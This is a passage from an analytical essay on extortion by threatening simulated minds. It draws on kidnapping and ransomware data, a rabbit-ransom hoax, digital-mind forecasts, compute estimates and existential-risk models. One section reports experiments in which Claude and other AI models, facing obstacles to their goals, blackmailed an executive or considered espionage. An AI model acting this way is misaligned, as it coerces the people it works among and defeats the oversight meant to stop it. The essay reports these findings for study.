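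He suggests that kidnappers may not know about the policy, believe it or care about it. Unknown perpetrators, probably mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and a gang will take a family's money instead of a government's. Refusal can also divert kidnappers to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began seizing company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

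These findings conflict less than they seem to. Brandt and colleagues accept that terrorists will go on kidnapping Americans, and claim only that there would have been more victims if the United States had paid. Counting victims by nationality can't refute that, because the count also depends on how many Americans are abroad and where they go. But the statistical estimate has a similar weakness. Jenkins points out that some of al-Qaeda's kidnappers were operating in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find, which may explain part of the rise in European victims. He admits that his own evidence is weak, but thinks there is a stronger case that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. For example, after Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, it released 40 for the German ambassador the next year and then 70 for the Swiss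 one. He thinks catching the kidnappers matters more than either policy.

Refusing to pay seems to make things worse for the hostages. A West Point study that Jenkins cites found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries. According to New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners they took, but only two of eight Americans. Eight is a small sample, and Jenkins adds that hatred of the United States probably explains some of the difference. New America also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took.

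That last finding may not carry over to simulations. Kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach and find out later who might pay, whereas Alice has to choose Bob before she has any hostages. She would therefore have more reason to check whether he has refused demands before. But arrest, the remedy Jenkins trusts most, would be difficult if she could hide her computer.

### Ransomware: fewer payments and more attacks

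Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, then encrypt its data, steal it, or both, and demand money. A stolen file is more like a simulated hostage than a kidnapped person is, because the gang can copy it as often as it likes and publish it almost for free.

Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 78.9 per cent of ransomware victims paid in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives 72.2 per cent for 2023. Coveware, which advises victims, reports that 23 per cent of its own clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* (2025). A Coveware specialist put the rate at 19 per cent for the second quarter of 2026 in ASCII.jp's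 *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026).

The share of victims who pay may not have fallen this steeply. TechRadar reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for 2024, and says that in 2025 attacks rose by half while the number of payments stayed roughly flat. That would put the 2025 rate at about 42 per cent, rather than 28. The security company Sophos (2026) found that 48 per cent of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, close to its average for the past four years.

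Gangs have meanwhile claimed more attacks. They listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) gives a separate count of 2,627 claimed attacks, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, though the organisations had confirmed only 247. These lists are an imperfect measure of attacks because gangs use them to pressure victims who haven't paid. If fewer victims pay, the lists will grow even if the number of attacks doesn't.

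Gangs may keep attacking for several reasons. Nord Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), thinks that gangs have regrouped after police action, and that stealing data without encrypting it lets one group hit many victims with far less effort. The second explanation fits the game-theoretic result that refusals do little to deter someone whose threats are easy to make.

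Gangs can also make up for refusals by getting more from the victims who do pay. The median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, according to Chainalysis. Total payments still fell by 8 per cent, to about $820 million, according to LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques (études)* (2026). The number of attacks rose by half, so gangs earned almost 40 per cent less per attack. Refusal has probably made attacks less profitable, but it has not yet made them rare. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if victims had kept paying as often as before.

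In some of the largest cases where victims refused to pay, the attackers carried out their threats. The state government of Berlin refused a demand for 30 bitcoin in 2026, and a gang called Rhysida published about 5.8 terabytes of its data. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused to pay 10 million francs, and its attackers leaked 201 gigabytes.

Paying doesn't reliably end the matter either. The specialist who spoke to ASCII.jp knew of a victim that had paid eight times. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police broke up the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 another gang stole customer records from the company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. Coveware thinks victims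 increasingly refuse to pay because they have noticed such cases.

Bob would have the same problem with Alice. Even if she stopped her program when he yielded, she could store the minds' files at almost no cost and threaten him with the same minds a year later. Anyone who stole the files could also threaten him with them.

The ransomware figures don't measure how many people would pay to protect strangers, because a company that pays is usually trying to restore its own systems or to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

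### A rabbit held to ransom

Threats to hurt animals are a closer analogy to threats against simulated minds, because the target suffers only if he cares about the victim. Many people care deeply about animals, and animals are easy to hurt, yet extortionists seldom make such threats.

The best-known attempt was SaveToby.com, a website that appeared in early 2005. It showed photographs of a pet rabbit and said his owner would kill and eat him unless readers sent $50,000 by 30 June. The fact-checking site Snopes rated the threat false in *Donations To Save Rabbit* (2005) and reported that the running total of donations, $16,380.18 on 1 March, was altered now and then to make it look as though people were giving. PayPal eventually closed the account that took the money. The House Rabbit Society, an animal-welfare group, also thinks the site was most likely a hoax, but believes that people sent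 it thousands of dollars.

Toby was still alive after the deadline passed. Goldman reports in *What Happened to Toby the Rabbit?* that the owners blamed PayPal for the shortfall and then promised to spare him if people bought their book. Sachs's 2006 law-review comment on the case gives the new deadline as 6 November 2006. No rabbit seems to have died. Other sites copied the idea, including one that demanded a million euros for a rabbit named Bernd.

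So the case is poor evidence that altruists are easy to extort, since nobody can say how much they really gave. It does suggest that a threat can bring in some money even if whoever makes it doesn't mean it.

One explanation for why there are so few cases like this is that extortionists have little to gain. People who care about animals are scattered and disorganised, and most of them have nothing an extortionist especially wants. If concern for digital minds spreads in the same haphazard way, the people who feel it would have the same protection. A government or powerful company that cared about digital minds when its rivals did not would lack that protection because, like Bob with his deciding vote, it would have something worth extorting.

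Another explanation is that one rabbit makes no difference to the amount of suffering in the world. Goldman, in *SaveToby.com*, thought the joke was that people eat rabbits and other livestock every day. An animal advocate writing in the Harvard Law Record urged readers to become vegetarian instead of sending extortion money. Someone with $50,000 to spend on animals could surely help more of them in other ways. The same reply would work against a threat to digital minds if many such minds were already suffering and money could help them. It would fail if the threatener's victims were the only digital minds suffering, or far outnumbered the others. They could easily outnumber the others, since digital minds would be much easier to multiply than rabbits.

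A third possibility is that animal lovers refuse to pay because they know that paying for Toby would probably lead to another demand, this time for Bernd. This reasoning applies equally well to digital minds, but some people who read about Toby apparently paid anyway.

PayPal could cut off Toby's owner, but no payment company could stop Alice from demanding a vote. The law may not help much either. Sachs could treat the website as a puzzle about extortion and the right to destroy one's property because people are generally allowed to kill and eat their own rabbits. Threats against digital minds would raise the same puzzle if the law regarded those minds as the property of whoever owned the computer.

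Such threats may also be more common than they look. Suppose a political party that doesn't care about farm animals proposes to abolish the rules that protect them, intending to drop the idea in return for a tax cut. Its opponents would be accepting the tax cut to prevent harm to animals, but few people would call it a ransom. A government could use digital minds as a bargaining chip in the same way.

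### Do AI agents make threats?

In all these cases, people made the threats. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, investigated whether AI agents would make threats to reach their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's report, *Agentic Misalignment*. In one experiment, Claude had access to emails that revealed an executive's affair, and it could try to prevent something that was about to happen. It wrote to the executive and threatened to tell his wife and his superiors.

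Anthropic also tested other companies' models and reported that those from every major provider in the study showed at least some willingness to do harmful things, such as blackmail or corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. But the experiments put models in a situation where blackmail was an obvious way out, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would use it in ordinary work. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

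The report attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. That is an interpretation, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a language model intends anything, though whether it does may not matter much to the person who receives the threat.

This was ordinary blackmail. The secret already existed, Claude could reveal it with one email, and the harm would fall on the executive and his family. Claude didn't have to create any victims or convince anyone that they could feel. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an AI system might make threats without being asked to, but it didn't test whether one would simulate hostages to do so. The surrogate-goal experiments tested how models respond to threats, and they didn't involve simulated hostages either.

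AI has since been involved in real extortion. In July 2026 researchers identified a ransomware campaign, JadePuffer, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as probably the first driven entirely by AI. If criminals directed the system, the case shows that AI can carry out extortion for people, which is different from a model deciding on blackmail by itself. Like other ransomware attacks, it held computer systems and data hostage.

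## Estimates of whether such simulations are possible and whom they would move

Nobody yet knows how to make a simulated mind, so nobody can hold one hostage. Researchers have tried to estimate when this might change and how much computing power a simulated mind would need, but they know much less about who would make concessions to protect one.

### What experts expect

Saad sees about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. By "large" he means at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. If such simulations become feasible, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that people will intentionally run thousands of them. He sees about a 40 per cent chance that people will run that many without believing that anyone inside is conscious. He also sees about a 25 per cent chance that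 nobody will run so many, perhaps because humans ban them or because AI systems take control and choose not to.

These figures add up to 125 per cent because the first two possibilities overlap. People might knowingly run some simulations with conscious minds and unknowingly run others, or those running the same simulation might disagree about whether it contains any. If the chance of neither is 25 per cent, the chance of both must also be 25 per cent. Combined with the 60 per cent for feasibility, Saad's numbers give a 36 per cent chance that people will intentionally run conscious simulations in the thousands. The chance of threats could be higher, because Alice needs only one simulation to carry out her threat, and none if Bob gives in.

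Saad's figures are one philosopher's judgement. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people related questions in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

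| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90 per cent |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73 per cent |
| By 2030? | 20 per cent |
| By 2040? | 40 per cent |
| By 2050? | 50 per cent |
| By 2100? | 65 per cent |

Many respondents lowered their answers to allow for a catastrophe that would stop anyone from building digital minds, so their answers would presumably be higher if they knew that civilisation would survive.

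A single digital mind of any kind would count in this survey, whereas Saad's 60 per cent is for a whole simulated society. But most respondents expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent thought digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a million humans within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. A few expected much slower growth, so the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

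Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The differences between groups give some support to this warning. Digital-minds researchers and AI specialists both gave a median probability of about 50 per cent for a digital mind by 2040, while the philosophers and other academics gave 35 per cent. The professional forecasters, who have the most practice at prediction, gave 15 per cent, but there were only seven of them, too few to support a firm conclusion.

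A more recent estimate, Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), counts AI systems that have traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. His median forecasts for different uses add up to about 5 million such systems in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. One use is the "simulant", a character who lives a whole life in a virtual world for other people's research or amusement. Shiller calls simulants highly speculative but thinks they could become the largest group. Systems like these could serve as hostages even if they felt nothing, as long as Bob believed they did.

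### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey thought that brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but that machine-learning systems would probably become capable of it first. Machine-learning systems might be enough for Alice's threat. But to threaten Bob with copies of himself, she would probably need a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces both a brain's behaviour and the internal causes of that behaviour.

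Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a model that fits both.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, about 300 neurons | Complete, from about ten worms | About half | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
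| Fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons | Complete for a male and a female brain | Tens of thousands | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
| Mouse, about 70 million neurons | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million | Detailed models of parts of the cortex |
| Human, about 86 billion neurons | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Small samples, in hospital patients | Simplified models that test whether computers can cope with the scale |

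Even in the cubic millimetre of human brain, researchers have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. A deeper problem is that nobody knows which biological details an emulation has to include.

Progress on mapping the brain's wiring has been fast. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that checking a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. It says the whole map could now take about five years and cost $100 million, and predicts that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. But a simulation needs more than a map. Scientists published the first wiring map of a worm in 1986, and almost forty years later, models of the worm could reproduce only basic behaviours.

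According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the start-up Eon Systems says it has connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, and it plans to emulate a mouse within two years. It has released the brain model, which draws on a 2024 paper, but not the connection to the body, which is the new part.

In September 2026, after the release of a wiring map of the male fly's nervous system, social media users posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. One Reddit user suggested that they were torturing the fly and building Roko's basilisk. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The fly in the best-known video could play only the one music track it had learned.

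Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of an emulation. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, attached a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a real fly, although the combination made no biological sense. Alice could likewise show Bob a convincing video of minds in distress without having emulated anyone. The reaction to the virtual fly suggests that some people would believe her.

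### How many minds could one data centre run?

Suppose Alice's data centre uses one gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Shiller lists a current Nvidia chip, the B200, that uses 1,000 watts and can perform up to 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (It can perform up to four times as many on less precise 4-bit numbers.) Leaving aside cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt would power a million of these chips, which could perform

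1,000,000 × 4.5 × 10^15 = 4.5 × 10^21 operations per second.

Dividing this by the computation one mind needs gives the number of minds she could run in real time. Published estimates of that computation differ enormously:

- 10^13 operations per second is Shiller's lowest figure for a humanlike mind. It assumes that much of the brain does work a mind could do without, such as regulating the body.
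- 10^15 is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's preferred estimate for matching what a human brain can do.
- 10^16 is the reference value in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), from a range of 10^15 to 10^17.
- 10^20 is roughly the peak speed of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips built by the company xAI. Zanichelli and colleagues think a moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster of about that size.

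| Operations per second for each mind | Minds that one gigawatt could run | Power needed for a trillion minds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | 450 million | 2,200 gigawatts |
| 10^15 | 4.5 million | 220,000 gigawatts |
| 10^16 (middle) | 450,000 | 2.2 million gigawatts |
| 10^20 (high) | 45 | 22 billion gigawatts |

Some published estimates go as high as 10^30, in which case a single mind would need more than 200 million such data centres.

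On the two lowest estimates, one data centre could therefore carry out Alice's original threat to run a million minds, if anyone learns how to write the program, but it could not run a trillion. The world generates about 3,400 gigawatts of electricity on average. A trillion minds would use about two-thirds of that on the low estimate and about 650 times the world's output on the middle one. Even on the low estimate, they would need 2.2 billion chips, and Shiller thinks the industry makes the equivalent of about 5 million a year.

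These figures could be too high or too low. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that memory and the connections between chips would probably limit an emulation before raw speed did. But they think that programs which do most of their calculations only when a neuron fires could reduce the computation by a factor of a hundred or more. Shiller says the energy efficiency of chips is rising by about 40 per cent a year. If that continued, it would take about 23 years on the low estimate, and 43 on the middle one, before one gigawatt could run a trillion minds.

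He doesn't assume that progress will continue at the present pace. In his scenarios for 2050, all the world's AI chips together could perform between 10^23 and 3 × 10^27 operations per second. By Carlsmith's estimate, a trillion minds would need about a third of this capacity in the most optimistic scenario and more than all of it in the others. Anyone who could carry out such a threat would control a large share of the world's computers and could not easily hide them.

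Alice could reach a trillion with less computing power by running the minds slowly. On Carlsmith's estimate, her data centre could give each of a trillion minds one second of experience every two and a half days, if she had room to store them all. She could then truthfully say that a trillion minds were suffering, but a year of this would contain only as much pain as a year of running 4.5 million minds at normal speed. Bob should therefore ask how much experience her machines can produce, as well as how many victims she has.

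The calculation also suggests that simulated hostages may not be cheap. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to simulate a million minds in pain for a year would cost Alice about $4 million on the low estimate, $390 million on Carlsmith's and $4 billion on the middle one. Few people would pay $4 billion to punish a single voter. But if the low estimate is right, or chips improve enough, the cost would be low enough that even frequent refusals would not deter her.

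### Who would give in?

A threatener also needs a target who cares about simulated minds. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one, but to underestimate how much those minds could suffer or flourish. They predicted moderate support for protecting digital minds from harm and only limited support for giving them full civil rights.

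Caviola and Saad also cite a survey of AI researchers and the American public by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025). The median respondent in each group thought there was an even chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050. But people who expect such systems may not grant them moral standing, and those who do may still not give up anything important for them. Many people care about animals, for example, yet extortionists seldom threaten to harm animals.

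The people who could concede the most to such a threat seem to have thought very little about digital minds. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for the arrival of digital minds, and of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged that current AI development might produce them.

*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this indifference as a reason to doubt that simulation threats would work. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Its author imagines someone telling the president of the United States that vast numbers of simulated beings will be tortured unless he obeys. The president would think the person was crazy and ignore the threat, whereas one identifiable American victim might affect his chances of re-election. Even a philosopher who takes digital suffering seriously has a family,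 a career and a body, and a threatener could target any of those with less effort.

This objection is convincing for most targets today. If Alice wants Bob's vote, threatening to ruin his career would cost her far less than $390 million, and she wouldn't have to persuade him that software can feel. But the objection is weaker when ordinary threats are hard to carry out. Bob may have bodyguards, or he may have handed his decision to an AI agent that has no family or career but gives great weight to the welfare of digital minds. Ordinary threats are also limited in scale. Alice can ruin Bob's career only once, but if he cares about every simulated victim, she can make her threat worse by adding more. And if she already runs millions of digital workers for profit, she has potential hostages without building anything new.

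The objection is also based on how much people care now. If more governments come to care about digital minds, indifferent rivals will have more targets, but there will be fewer such rivals. Suppose there are ten governments, and only the indifferent ones would threaten simulated minds. If one government cares, the other nine could threaten it, which makes nine possible threats. If five care, the other five could threaten each of them, which makes 25. If nine care, the number falls back to nine, and if all ten care, it is zero.

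On these assumptions, wider concern increases exposure until about half of the governments share it, and reduces exposure after that. Concern may stay near that halfway point for a long time, because respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected societies to remain divided over digital minds. The rise in exposure is still a poor reason to discourage concern. Saad estimates a substantial chance that people will run huge numbers of conscious minds without realising it, and only people who care about such minds are likely to look for them. Governments that care could reduce their exposure by agreeing on protections with their rivals before either side has hostages.

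### Why so little is published

Some people who worry about s-risks avoid discussing these threats in public because they fear that a future AI system could learn from what they write. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argues against this caution on the grounds that a superintelligent system would have read the whole internet and would find the idea obvious anyway, since people have threatened each other with eternal torment for thousands of years. It also expresses doubt that a small, closed group can solve such a complicated problem.

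A commenter agreed that these arguments had some merit but thought there were plausible replies, and recommended keeping roughly the present level of caution. The commenter was more worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which a dangerous idea that many people could publish becomes public as soon as one of them wrongly judges it harmless. The commenter therefore advised people to talk privately with those who are more worried before publishing. The post's author replied that they had already done so and had heard nothing that changed their mind.

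The commenter seems right that a public debate on this question will lean towards openness, because defending caution may require people to reveal what they want to keep quiet. The author's argument is stronger for the general idea, which has been in print for years. Caution makes more sense for details that would help someone carry out a threat.

This reticence makes the published record hard to interpret. Bostrom, Sotala and Gloor, and Saad may have written so briefly about simulation threats out of caution, or because they had little more to say. If researchers withhold the arguments that alarm them most, published work will make the danger look smaller than they believe it is. But nobody outside their circle can check those arguments, so readers have no good reason to assume they are sound. The same caution may discourage useful experiments, such as testing whether an AI agent would threaten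 simulated hostages or give in to someone who did.

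## Comparison with standard existential-risk analysis

Researchers can ask what kind of catastrophe a simulation threat could cause even if they say little about how likely such threats are. An existential catastrophe requires a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, while an s-risk requires suffering on an astronomical scale. A simulation threat could lead to one without the other, depending on whether the threatener carries it out, the target gives in, someone destroys or withholds a digital population, or defending against the threat uses up resources that a good future needs.

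### Four routes to catastrophe

Carrying out the threat is the most direct route to an s-risk. The 2016 definition of s-risks included an example in which some event adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to a future containing 10^35 happy ones. That is far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, but the happy individuals still outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one. If happiness and suffering weigh equally, making the unhappy individuals happy would improve this future by only about one part in five billion. The event is therefore an s-risk but not an existential risk. A single threatener might be able to cause it, since one star could perhaps support 10^25 minds.

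LessWrong's wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* instead treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk, because they threaten to curtail humanity's potential permanently and drastically. This is right about a future that consists mostly of suffering. But a future with 10^35 happy lives keeps nearly all of humanity's potential even if it also contains torture, unless no amount of happiness can make up for torture.

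Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes that help show where the two kinds of risk overlap. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", part of the population at some time suffers more than everyone in Earth's history combined. In a "net suffering outcome", miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some time. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", they outnumber happy lives over the whole of history. A threatener who ran an enormous simulation for a century and then stopped could cause the first two, but happy lives might still outnumber miserable ones over the whole of history. Classical utilitarians might accept either of the first two if it led to more happiness later, but they would want to avoid the third under all circumstances, so for them only the third is clearly an existential catastrophe.

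Giving in to a threat can cause an existential catastrophe even if no simulated mind suffers. Humanity would have died out if it had obeyed the aliens' ultimatum. Handing over resources does its damage more gradually. If a group gives up a tenth of what it has left each time someone threatens it, after 22 threats it has less than a tenth of what it started with.

Those losses could be permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker because the distances between stars are great. If so, a threatener who extorted claims to stars before anyone settled them might keep those stars forever. This would be an s-risk only if the threatener used its gains in a way that caused vast suffering.

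Destroying digital minds painlessly, or never creating them, is not an s-risk, but it is an existential risk if those minds would have provided most of the future's value and nobody can replace them. Whether this holds depends on population ethics. Most threateners would control too little of the future's value to pose an existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a group might deter attackers by threatening to destroy the resources they want. Carrying out such a threat could permanently ruin a star system, but that would be one of about 10^22 within reach.

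Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, worry less about threats to destroy or withhold good things than about threats to do harm. They think a threatener can usually exert more pressure with the same resources by threatening harm. However, they add that the law today offers far fewer remedies against threats to withhold a great deal of good.

Defending against these threats could be ruinous even if nobody ever carried one out. Rival powers might devote most of their computers to a brain race, or a world government might monitor every computer forever. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar choice about bioterrorism, in which a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. The 5 per cent loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe,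 but it is about five times as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Permanent surveillance to prevent simulation threats could likewise do more harm than it prevents.

| Route | Is it an existential risk? | Is it an s-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| **The threatener carries out the threat** | Only if the suffering cancels most of the future's value | Yes, if the simulation is large enough |
| **The target gives in** | Yes, if the loss is drastic and permanent | Only if the threatener then causes vast suffering |
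| **Someone destroys or withholds digital minds** | Yes, if they would have provided most of the future's value and nobody can replace them | No |
| **Defence uses up resources** | Only if it takes most of what the future could have been worth | Only if the defences contain vast numbers of suffering minds |

### How moral trade opens the way to threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill come to the subject of threats through an argument for optimism. They believe only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, and most people probably won't aim for one of them. But groups that want different things might each get most of what they want by trading. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar world, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy humans can reach, and both would be close to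 their ideal.

People who care about digital minds could likewise pay others to treat those minds well, which might not cost much. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make such bargains easier, because it could search for good deals and enforce contracts that nobody can break.

To trade with Bob, Alice needs to know what he values, and he needs to be sure that she will keep her word. Both conditions would also help her threaten him. If he would pay her to make digital minds happier, she can ask how much more he would pay her not to torture them. Both sides think the world is no worse after a trade than before it, but after a threat Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he pays or refuses.

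Bob's side could lose heavily even if every threat succeeded and nobody ran any simulations of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

Threats that are carried out could do even more damage for the resources they use, because bad things may count for more than good ones. Some moral theories give suffering extra weight, and others limit how good a future can be but not how bad. Even if a theory gives harms and benefits equal weight, causing certain harms might take far fewer resources than producing benefits of the same size.

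### What 1 per cent of the future could do

Suppose that executed threats use a share *s* of all resources. Each unit spent on them does *w* times as much harm as the best use of a unit would do good. The other resources have an average value of *g* per unit, where 1 is the best possible. The future is then worth

(1 − *s*) × *g* − *s* × *w*.

Moorhouse and MacAskill take the case where *s* is 1 per cent. If harms and benefits weigh equally and all other resources go to their best use, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, because the remaining 1 per cent of resources does harm instead of good. If harms weigh 100 times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than no future at all.

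Setting *g* at 1 is generous. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. With *g* at 0.1, the same threats make the future worse than nothing if harms count more than about ten times as much as benefits.

The result also depends on whether a moral theory caps the value of a future, and on how it combines good and bad. Imagine a future with 100,000 units of resources, of which threateners use 1,000 to do harm, while each of the other 99,000 produces one unit of good. Suppose some theories cap the value of any future at 100, which humanity could reach with a thousandth of its resources. These theories might subtract the harm from the good before applying the cap, or score the two separately and then add the scores.

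| Moral theory | Value of this future | Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdict on reaching a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100, harm subtracted first, equal weights | 100, the maximum | Likely |
| Ceiling of 100, harm subtracted first, harms weigh 100 times as much | −1,000 | Unlikely |
| Ceiling of 100 and floor of −100, scored separately | 0 | Unlikely, and the future is worth at most zero |
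| Ceiling of 100 and no floor, scored separately | −900 | Unlikely, and the future is probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling, equal weights | 98,000 out of 100,000 | Uncertain |
| No ceiling, harms weigh 100 times as much | −1,000 | Unlikely |

The verdict in the fifth row is only "uncertain" because the example assumes that everyone except the threateners uses resources well. In reality, other groups would probably want most of the universe for their own purposes. Two groups that want unlimited amounts of different things gain little by trading, unless the same resources can satisfy both. For instance, if one group wants minds to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, they could agree to create minds that are both.

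Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, "even if doing so is itself costly". They warn that such threats could make futures based on trade worse than extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument shows how much it would matter if carrying out threats took 1 per cent of all resources, but it doesn't show that this share is realistic. One per cent of the reachable star systems is 10^20 systems. A threatener who used that many to carry out threats couldn't use them for anything else, whereas successful threats would use almost nothing. The game-theoretic models give reasons why some threats fail and are carried out, but nobody has used them to estimate what share of a whole civilisation's resources this would take. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the issue in much depth.

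A reader of MacAskill's summary raised a different doubt, asking whether, if there are objective moral truths, more intelligent beings would become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views, so that blackmail would do less harm. This might help with threateners who act on mistaken principles, but not with those who have none, because someone can know what is right and not care about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this possibility elsewhere in the essay.

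### Why a threat is unlike an asteroid

Analysts usually assign an extinction risk a probability per century. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting for 100 centuries, and halving the risk raises that chance to about 61 per cent. This approach works well for asteroids because people's fear of them doesn't affect how likely they are to hit Earth.

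Simulation threats have no fixed rate, because a threatener chooses a target for what it values and how it is likely to respond. Let *m* be the chance that someone makes a threat, *y* the chance that the target yields, and *e* the chance that the threatener goes ahead after a refusal. If yielding costs *C* and an executed threat costs *X*, the expected loss is

*m* × [*y* × *C* + (1 − *y*) × *e* × *X*].

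Suppose *C* is 10, *X* is 100 and *e* is one half. A target that always yields expects to lose 10*m*, and one that always refuses expects to lose 50*m*, so an analyst who treated *m* as fixed would recommend yielding. But if a policy of refusing reduces the chance of a threat from 40 per cent to 5, the expected loss falls from 4 to 2.5, whereas if it reduces the chance only to 20 per cent, the loss rises to 10. The past frequency of threats depends on how earlier targets behaved, so it can't show how much refusing would reduce the chance.

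Simulation threats differ from the risks in standard analysis partly in degree. Terrorists and nuclear powers also respond to what their opponents do, so a single probability per century is a simplification for those risks too. More unusually, a threat to torture simulated strangers has no force against a target who doesn't care about them, whereas a nuclear war kills people regardless of what they care about.

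Preventing extinction doesn't remove this danger, and it may increase the number of parties who can make threats. If *n* independent powers survive, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ways to pair a threatener with a target, so ten powers make 90 pairs and a hundred make 9,900. Most of these pairs might never come into conflict, but a civilisation that spread across many star systems would have far more pairs than one confined to Earth.

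One reply is that survival gives later generations time to work out what matters and to deal with such dangers. The guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes this argument and gives two reasons for doubt. Civilisations in different star systems might be too far apart to coordinate, and the futures with the most suffering tend to be ones in which humane values already no longer guide what happens. These reasons weaken the case for dealing with extinction first and suffering later, but they don't show that preventing extinction is a mistake. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one kind of risk without increasing the other, because people who disagree about the trade-off could all support them.

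### Should people aim only to reduce existential risk?

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against it. The rule makes sense if almost every possible future is either extremely good or nearly worthless, an assumption the article calls Dichotomy. In that case, the only way to make much difference is to shift the world from a nearly worthless future to an extremely good one. Bostrom has accepted that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the value of possible futures varies continuously between these extremes.

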